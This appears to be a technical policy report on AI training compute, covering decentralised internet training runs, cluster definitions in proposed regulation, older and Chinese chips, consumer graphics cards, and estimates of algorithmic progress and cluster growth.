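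Decoupled training could be useful to large companies even inside one data centre. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster's failures, ordinary training spent 58% of the available time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Decoupled training with eight groups reached 88%, and the models scored about equally well on tests. However, the experiments used only thousands of real chips, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters and 141 billion training tokens, which comes to less than 10^22 FLOP.

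Other researchers divide the model between sites, so no site has to hold all of it. This gets easier as models grow, because doubling a layer's width doubles the size of the activations that sites exchange but quadruples the calculations between exchanges. The company Pluralis Research has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the activations up to a hundredfold.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores, needs less communication between machines than the main training run. Many machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while others update the current version. Prime Intellect, a start-up, coordinated more than 800 machines this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model, starting from an existing model.

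### The largest public runs

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model that anyone has publicly trained from scratch over the internet. Training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8×10^23 FLOP by the six-operations rule. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in ordinary clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested all five models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

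| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% |

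Covenant-72B matched the two cluster-trained models on this test and did slightly worse on some others. The comparison is a poor measure of how much quality is lost through low-communication training, because the models used different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, it rules out a drastic loss at this size.

Participants in the run trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which trained a smaller model, was 82%. Most of the improvement came from compression. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds, which reduced the data sent by a factor of 146.

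The links were probably faster than Lidin and colleagues indicate. They give limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, but each participant had to download up to 20 compressed updates per round, each about 2 GB. Downloading 20 updates at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The 70-second figure makes sense if the limits are in megabytes per second, which would mean a download speed of about 4 Gb/s, fast for a home but ordinary for a data centre.

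The run was also small. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. If each had the minimum of eight B200s, they had about 135 in total, fewer GPUs than two GB200 racks hold. The batch sizes and round times imply that training took about 80 days at an average of 7×10^16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the network's speed at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. At the lower figure, the network was more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres.

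In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubts. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3×10^27 FLOP, but the hardware's owners would need an incentive similar to Bitcoin's to take part.

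### What a network-speed definition covers

The cluster rule that the US proposed in 2024 counted machines together only if links of more than 300 Gbit/s joined them. This suits ordinary training, in which each H100 has its own 400 Gbit/s link. But low-communication training lets sites work on one model over links about a hundredth as fast, and under the rule each site would be a separate cluster. Lowering the threshold to a few Gbit/s would not solve the problem, because it would also group unrelated machines that have good internet connections.

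So far this has mattered little. Covenant-72B's chips would have been about 300 times too slow to reach the 10^20 threshold even if they had all been in a single room, while each site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example would exceed it several times over alone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) draws a similar distinction between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train models over the internet. There are few such companies, and their sites are easy to find.

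The definition is weakest between these extremes, where many sites could each be below the threshold but together far exceed it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests, based on modelling, that large runs don't need a single large cluster, though the efficiency loss from distributing them grows with scale. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications for training among the field's unsolved problems.

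In principle, a model threshold avoids this difficulty because it is based on the number of operations in a run, wherever the chips are. But a regulator that relies on large data centres to find such runs could miss one that does not use them. Epoch AI concludes that the size of internet training runs therefore limits which models this kind of regulation can reach.

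## Older data-centre chips and consumer graphics cards

A developer who cannot get the newest chips can partly compensate by using a larger number of older ones. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, 93,000 A100s or 138,000 RTX 5090s (Nvidia's top gaming cards), assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. Slower hardware may also run further below its peak speed. In 2026 the Chinese company Meituan trained a model with about 10^25 FLOP on more than 50,000 domestic chips, which together did about as much computation as 10,000 H800s would have.

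### How the chips compare

The table compares the two older Nvidia data-centre chips with the RTX 5090 and two Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Computing speeds exclude sparsity, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links between chips (GB/s) | Power (W) | Chips equal to one H100 |
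|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 400 | 3.2 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 32 | 1.8 | 128 | 575 | 4.7 |
| Ascend 910C | 758 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | – | 1.3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,016 | – | 1.8 |

Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, 16 times the speed in the table, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At its 2025 price of under $2,500, the card still gives at least 2.2 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100 at $26,000.

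Figures for Chinese chips are less certain. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, and uses an outside estimate of about 400 trillion operations per second. *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives 295 trillion for the same chip. It also gives 379 trillion for each of the two pieces of silicon in a 910C, which add up to the table's 758. The 910C's memory and link speeds come from Tom's Hardware, and the 950DT's figures come from Lockwood's online reference on AI hardware.

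The 950DT is the newer of the two Ascend chips, but it is slower at 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cut the area of each piece of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because the Chinese factory that makes them produces too many defective large pieces. The 950DT adds support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, but its 8-bit speed is only about half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

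### What it costs to use more and slower chips

The table shows what the 100-day run would need on each of the three Nvidia chips. The power figures include only the chips, running at maximum power. Electricity costs an illustrative ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and each server holds eight chips.

| Chip | Chips | Power | Electricity | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29,000 | 20 MW | $5 million | 3,700 |
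| A100 | 93,000 | 37 MW | $9 million | 11,600 |
| RTX 5090 | 138,000 | 79 MW | $19 million | 17,300 |

Anyone who can pay for a run of this size can afford the extra electricity. Getting a site with a 79-megawatt supply is harder, and cooling and the rest of each server would add to the power requirement.

Slower chips also take up more floor space. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks, so each rack provides about 18,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A rack of 72 GB300s provides ten times as much.

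Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Meta had an unexpected interruption about every three hours on 16,384 H100s. Matching that cluster's peak speed takes 77,000 RTX 5090s, and if each card caused interruptions as often as an H100 did, one would happen every 39 minutes. Losing ten minutes each time would waste 5% of the training time on the H100s and about a quarter of it on the RTX 5090s. Software that restarts quickly, or carries on without the failed card, would reduce the loss.

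Communication is a bigger problem for gaming cards, which have no NVLink and exchange data through PCIe, the standard slot on a computer's main board. Suppose a developer uses tensor parallelism to split each layer of a model among eight H100s. Matching their arithmetic speed takes 38 RTX 5090s. But each card still has to receive almost as much data per token as each H100 did, over a link with a seventh of the bandwidth, so communication takes about seven times as long. The developer would have to rely on methods that send less data, such as pipelines or the low-communication training described earlier.

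The Ascend chips have fast links, and their main disadvantage is software. Developers who switch to Chinese chips often have to write or rewrite basic routines, most of which are available ready-made for Nvidia's chips. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image-generating model trained on only 224 Chinese accelerators, which took substantial software engineering and help from the manufacturer's engineers. 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that when iFlytek moved its training to Ascend chips in 2023, Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project. At the project's peak, more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters.

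### Training on gaming cards

At 40% utilisation, one RTX 5090 performs about 2.6×10^21 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many card-years two sizes of run would take, which is also the number of cards needed to finish in one year. It includes a 20% case because slow links could easily halve utilisation.

| Run | Card-years at 40% | Power if finished in a year | Card-years at 20% | Power if finished in a year |
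|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 380 | 0.22 MW | 760 | 0.44 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,000 | 22 MW | 76,000 | 44 MW |

A modest company could carry out the smaller run. Its 380 cards would cost less than $1 million at the 2025 price and need about as much power as a large office building. For the larger run, 38,000 cards would cost up to $95 million, compared with $208 million for the 8,000 H100s that could do the same work in a year. At 20% utilisation, the cards would cost up to $189 million. That would remove most of the saving, even before the developer paid for five to ten times as many servers and network connections.

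Limited memory makes high utilisation difficult. Ordinary training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32 GB card can hold a model of at most 2 billion parameters, with no room left for activations. Training Llama 3.1 405B would require more than 200 cards just to store one copy of the model, and the cards would have to exchange data constantly over slow links.

Reported training runs on such cards are far smaller than frontier-scale runs. *Puro-2B* (2026) presents a 2-billion-parameter model trained on RTX 5090 hardware for less than $5,090. At an illustrative 50 cents per card-hour, that budget buys a little over one card-year, or about 3×10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more than 30,000 times larger.

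### The cost of being held to 2020 chips

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated what export controls would cost a developer who could never buy anything better than the A100 of 2020. The estimate assumes that everyone else's hardware doubles in performance per dollar every 2.1 years. The restricted developer's cost for the same run, relative to theirs, is therefore:

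cost penalty = 2^(years since 2020 ÷ 2.1)

This makes training nearly four times as expensive for the restricted developer in 2024, five times in 2025 and ten times in 2027. In Scharre's projection, a leading model that costs $650 million to train in 2025 would cost that developer more than $3 billion.

Scharre calls the result an upper bound because of two assumptions: that the controls work perfectly, and that the developer gets no better chips from anywhere, including Chinese factories. But Scharre also assumes that the developer can buy more old chips and run them for longer without engineering problems, and acknowledges that this probably understates the difficulty.

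Performance per dollar has since improved less than Scharre projected, partly because Nvidia has charged more for each new generation. In Epoch AI's sales data, a GB300 bought at the end of 2025 offered 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as an A100 bought in 2023 when measured in TPP, and 2.4 times as much when measured by 16-bit speed. Both ratios are well below the fivefold penalty Scharre projected for 2025.

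### What Chinese developers have trained

Chinese developers were never limited to the A100. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. In 2025 and 2026, several companies used domestic chips, as the table shows.

| Model | Developer | Domestic chips | Parameters (active) | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | More than 50,000, reportedly Ascend | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | All |
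| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 285 billion (17 billion) | All |
| DeepSeek model, adapted | Huawei-led team | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | 1.6 trillion | Post-training only |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | Moore Threads and a Beijing institute | About 1,000 MTT S5000 | 8 billion | All |

The Xing4.1-Preview figures come from Faisal (2026), *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*. The third row is a much weaker demonstration than the others because post-training adjusts a finished model and usually takes far less computation than the main training run. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the account of this post-training to the Shenzhen government. DeepSeek reportedly still used Nvidia chips to train V4, its 2026 model, and adapted it to run on Ascend afterwards. Feng (2026),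 in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chips run models well but struggle with training.

LongCat-2.0 is the best test so far. Meituan says the main training run took a little over a month, processed more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier saved state. At six operations per active parameter per token, 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens require about 1.0×10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

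The engineers had been preparing since 2023. They wrote their own versions of basic routines to fit chips with less memory and memory bandwidth than Nvidia's. According to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, they also cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and reached a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day.

Meituan's training speed of a trillion tokens a day works out to about 3.3×10^18 FLOP/s, or 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip if there were 50,000 chips. DeepSeek got about five times as much, 330 trillion, from each H800 when it trained V3. Meituan has not named its chip. Utilisation was about 9% if it was the 910C and about 17% to 23% if it was the older 910B, depending on which estimate of the 910B's peak speed is right.

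If the chips were 910Cs, we can roughly estimate the full cost penalty, including engineering problems. Lockwood prices a CloudMatrix 384 at $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip, which puts the cluster at more than $1 billion. At the speed Nvidia reported for DeepSeek-V3, about 2,350 GB300s could have done the same work in the same time for $94 million, at $40,000 each, so the penalty is a factor of 11. If servers and networking raised the cost of the Nvidia system by 50%, and it reached only 70% of its benchmark speed in a long run, the factor would be about 5. Scharre's formula gives 7 for 2026, so the projection may have been about right overall, with low utilisation making up for a smaller gap in price.

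A large company or a government could still afford a run at ten times the cost, but the supply of chips may be a tighter limit. At Meituan's speed per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 174,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, so one such run would need 12% of a year's production. That production is less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power, and many companies are competing for it. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that in December 2026 the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the main reason.

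### Retired data-centre chips

Old accelerators could in principle become a large, cheap source of computing power once their first owners replace them. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that customers bought about 4.3 million H100s and H200s from 2023 to 2025. Reselling just 1% of them would supply enough chips to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

Until late 2025, many people expected this to happen soon. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, arguing that the chips would lose their value much sooner. The shortage of 2026 gave owners a reason to keep them. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed their H100 contracts until 2028, when a chip installed in 2023 will be five years old. It adds that H100s can still offer the best value for some training work, and that higher rents lengthen a chip's useful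 life.

Owners are slow to retire a working chip because it costs much less to run than it earns. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about seven cents of electricity an hour, while a one-year rental contract brought in $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Even if cooling, repairs and space cost several times as much as the electricity, the owner would lose money by switching the chip off.

Retiring a chip makes sense when a new one would earn more from the same power and rack space. A Rubin chip performs about 2.8 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an A100, but only 1.6 times as many as an H100, so A100s are likely to go first. Owners must also be able to get replacements, and Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, still describes demand as greater than supply. If the surplus that some brokers reported later that month lasts, retirements could come sooner.

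There is little public evidence on how many accelerators owners have resold or scrapped, or on what buyers paid. Second-hand chips may also be less of a bargain than people hope, because as long as other buyers can use them, their prices should stay at a level where they cost about as much per operation as new chips, including their higher use of power and space. They would become very cheap only in a glut, or when the extra power and space cost nearly as much as buying new chips.

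### Running a model on a consumer card

Gaming cards are far more useful for running models than for training them. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and 12 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

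The comparison ends with models from August 2025. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But that estimate includes models of any size, and many are far too big for one card. LongCat-2.0, for example, would fill the memory of 27 RTX 5090s even at 4 bits per parameter.

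A model needs much less memory to run than to train. Its parameters can be rounded to about 4 bits once training is over, so Epoch AI assumes that running it takes 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus some space for the text it is processing. On that basis, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Training the same model in the ordinary way takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 640 GB, which is the memory of 20 cards.

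The difference in computation between running a model and training it is much greater. One RTX 5090 could hold Olmo 3.1 32B and read all its parameters about 100 times a second, which would let it generate up to 100 tokens a second for a single user. Training the model required 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which would take the same card about 450 years. Some of the small models in Epoch AI's comparison also depended on much larger ones. For example, DeepSeek made one small model by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on answers from R1, which has 671 billion parameters and would not fit on any gaming card.

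## Matching an older model and keeping up with the frontier

Most of the chip counts so far are for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A regulator may define a concerning run differently, for example as one that produces a model capable of serious cyberattacks or one of the most capable models of its time. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but it also presumes that every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

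The number of chips needed changes very differently under each meaning. The table starts from 100,000 chips in every case and keeps utilisation and training time constant. It assumes that each year chips get 1.6 times as fast, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three, and the leading clusters grow to 1.6 times as many chips.

| Meaning of "concerning" | What changes the number of chips | Chips now | Chips after three years |
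|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of compute | Faster chips | 100,000 | 24,000 |
| A fixed capability | Faster chips and better methods | 100,000 | 900 |
| Whatever leads the field | Growth of the leading clusters | 100,000 | 410,000 |

The threefold figure is by far the least certain of these assumptions.

### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the steps from money to results with two functions. The function f_h turns an investment i, in dollars, into a compute budget, in operations, so it represents hardware price-performance. The function f_a turns that budget into performance p, a measurable quantity such as a model's accuracy on test data. Together they give:

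p = f_a(f_h(i))

Each year, the same money buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces a better model. A developer therefore needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. They call the improvement in performance that a developer gets from a fixed budget the performance effect.

With steady growth, both effects depend on the same number. Suppose each year a dollar buys h times as many operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of a. After t years, i dollars achieve what i × (a × h)^t dollars would have achieved at the start, and the original performance costs 1/(a × h)^t as much.

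Suppose a large lab spends $500 million on a run and a small company spends $5 million. If h is 1.4, a middle value among the price-performance estimates given earlier, and a is 3, the company's money goes 4.2 times as far each year as it did the year before. The company reaches the lab's original performance after 3.2 years. With better hardware alone, it would need almost 14 years.

However, the lab also gets more out of each dollar, at the same rate as the company. If it still spends $500 million, its run is still worth 100 times as much compute as the company's. If it increases its spending 1.9-fold a year, as the owners of leading clusters have done, the ratio grows to about 780 by the time the company reaches the lab's old performance. Capabilities can therefore spread while the gap between leaders and followers widens.

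This simple version assumes that everyone benefits equally from progress. In practice, leading labs keep some of their methods secret, and companies such as Google design their own chips, so both functions are better for them.

Followers can still catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a larger budget improved accuracy very little. Pilz, Heim and Brown also distinguish performance from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear suddenly, which makes it hard to predict when a follower will reach it.

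### Repeating old results for less money

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, according to figures that Pilz, Heim and Brown cite. Their other figures let us roughly divide this 200-fold fall between better hardware and better methods. Hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over the period. Better methods halved the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months, which gives a factor of 40, ten times as large. Multiplying the two factors gives a 160-fold fall, close to the actual one.

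OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the price. If hardware improved at the same rate, better chips would explain a factor of two and everything else a factor of five, but this is only a guess because cloud prices do not follow hardware closely. Meanwhile, training a leading model became much more expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, more than 20 times the cost of GPT-3.

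The best-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts its original training cost at $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips over 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, his open project nanochat produced a slightly better model in 3.04 hours on eight H100s. At $24 an hour for the server, that cost $73, about 600 times less. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

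Karpathy credits hardware, software, training methods and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Other work on GPT-2 allows a rough split. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, cites two analyses of how much the compute needed to train a small version of GPT-2 has fallen since 2019. Both find that it fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. That leaves a factor of 15 to 22 for cheaper operations, which come from newer chips, lower prices and software that keeps the chips busier. Hardware's share of the gain would then be much larger than it was for ImageNet.

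Nanochat's later records all used the same type of server, so none of the further gains came from better chips. The first row of the table comes from Willison, in *nanochat*, and the others from nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

| Date | Hours on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 | $288 | First version |
| January 29, 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | Model design and training method |
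| February 2, 2026 | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers |
| February 5, 2026 | 2.76 | $66 | More text per training step |
| March 3, 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | Better training data |
| March 9, 2026 | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an automated research program |

By March, the cost had fallen to a thousandth of the original $43,000. The fall since October overstates the rate of progress, because Karpathy had not tuned the first version for this target. The same setup also doesn't always reach the target. When Karpathy repeated the March 3 run seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2, although the average was above it.

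In a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, participants cut the time to train a small model on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold improvement. METR sorted the 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from existing research sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and new inventions by 1.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from catching up with existing research.

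A few of the inventions have proved useful at much larger scale. Developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a training algorithm from the speedrun. But Karpathy's January run took only 4.3×10^19 FLOP, less than a two-millionth of 10^26, and costs probably do not fall as fast for models large enough to concern regulators.

### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. The term usually includes better training data. Researchers estimate it by comparing AI models of similar ability from different years, or by fitting a statistical model to the training compute, release dates and test scores of many AI models.

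The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that better methods had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives the threefold rate a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. A 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimates a threefold annual gain, while a second study by Ho and colleagues estimates sixfold and one by Scher sixteenfold.

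These estimates vary so much partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to compare. The estimates are more believable when the models compared were released further apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies that methods improve two- to fivefold a year. GPT-5, by contrast, came out only about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would imply a more than 200-million-fold improvement.

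Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It is higher than most of the others because it includes post-training. Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

### Gains that depend on scale

Controlled experiments on small models show much slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, reversed individual improvements from the previous decade, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. After adding estimates from other research for the improvements they could not test, they could still account for less than a 100-fold reduction, far short of 22,000-fold.

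Their explanation is that the most important improvements save more compute as models grow. The main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2017. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. They extrapolate that at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, most of the change from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of training text cuts it by another factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

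This extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. If it is roughly right, developers with small budgets have gained little from better methods. At 10^16 FLOP, methods improved about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware performance doubling every two years.

The result also makes it harder to predict the cost of matching a recent model from past rates. Developers can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once. A modern mixture-of-experts model appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when measured against an LSTM, but only because models keep growing, and its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. GPT-4 is already a transformer, so the compute needed to match it may fall more slowly than the historical average.

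Better data could keep the fall going. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two figures. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. Theirs gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold.

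Patel and Han expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything useful. They think better methods mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because training a big model with 2019 methods would often have become unstable or run out of memory.

| Estimate | Reduction in compute per year | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP |
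| Analyses cited by METR | 1.6–1.7× | – | Small GPT-2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | – | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | Published models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | Published models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | Published models |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | Judgement, including post-training |
| Scher | 16× | – | Published models |

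Developers who are catching up can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Compute figures for distilled models usually omit the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation can look like an improvement in methods. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does not help a leading developer go beyond the best existing model.

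The threefold rate seems a reasonable working figure for matching a large model, while about 1.6-fold has better support for small runs. Over a few years, the choice of rate greatly changes the number of chips needed. The 900 chips in the opening table would become about 6,000 at 1.6-fold and 24 at Ho's tenfold.

### The largest clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI clusters from 2019 to March 2025. The combined peak speed of the chips in a leading cluster grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Each year, leading clusters used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. This gain in chip speed is higher than the 1.38-fold annual gain for AI chips in general because the owners of leading clusters buy the best chips available.

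In early 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Its 16-bit speed of 2×10^20 FLOP/s was twice the cluster threshold in the American proposal. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so larger clusters may have existed.

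Companies pulled away from governments and universities over this period, as their leading clusters became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for the others. The largest public system, El Capitan at a US national laboratory, was 22% as fast as Colossus.

The fastest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required, so a large cluster does not necessarily mean an equally large run. Training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year, faster than cluster speed, partly because developers ran training for longer.

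Leading developers now publish little about the compute they use, so figures for 2026 are extrapolations. If the trend continued, the leading cluster in December 2026 would have about 450,000 chips and a 16-bit speed of 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the proposed threshold. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 3.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A run that used a tenth of that compute, as the largest runs did in the past, would take 3.5×10^26 FLOP. The lower figure may be more accurate, since Ho observes that capabilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute. For comparison, Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the largest of the 2026 runs described earlier, took about 10^25 FLOP.

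On the same trend, the leading cluster in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues think chip production and investment could support this, but nine gigawatts is more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies might have to split a training run across several sites.

According to an outside comment that MIT CSAIL, a university computer science laboratory, published with the 2024 study, most progress in language models comes from compute as long as budgets grow at least fourfold a year. If spending grows more slowly, better methods could account for the larger share. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a less hopeful possibility, that progress in methods would slow too because developers need ever larger training runs to benefit from it.

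### Whether cheaper hardware changes the risk

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should treat better methods and cheaper hardware differently. Better methods make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP more capable, and may make it more dangerous. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford to train such a model, but the same run produces the same model whether it costs $200 million or $20 million, so the risk from a model at that level of compute doesn't change. They therefore suspect a misunderstanding in the AI Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to change its compute threshold.

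The argument is nearly right for a single model, except that 4-bit training makes the model slightly less capable for the same amount of compute.

The argument is less convincing for society as a whole. Heim and Koessler themselves say that risk depends partly on the number of malicious actors and their abilities, and cheaper hardware lets more of them train a powerful model. Even well-meaning developers add to the risk, since each new one could have its model stolen or release it carelessly. Pilz, Heim and Brown likewise expect wider access to make coordination harder and accidents and misuse more likely.

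Cheaper hardware also affects what people can do with a finished model, an effect that measures of training compute do not capture. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and a colleague estimate that early reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. These models also cost more to run, so a user with cheaper chips can afford longer reasoning or more copies of the same model.

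Developers use a great deal of compute on experiments, so cheaper chips also let them try more ideas for improving their methods. Large experiments may be especially valuable, because Gundlach and colleagues find that some of the most important improvements look modest in small ones. Some of today's hardware progress will therefore lead to better methods later, which, unlike cheaper chips alone, change what a run of 10^26 FLOP can produce.

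Higher hardware rental prices in 2026, however, meant that fewer renters could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, even as hardware buyers got more computing power for their money. Many people gain access to AI models without training anything, by running open-weight models.

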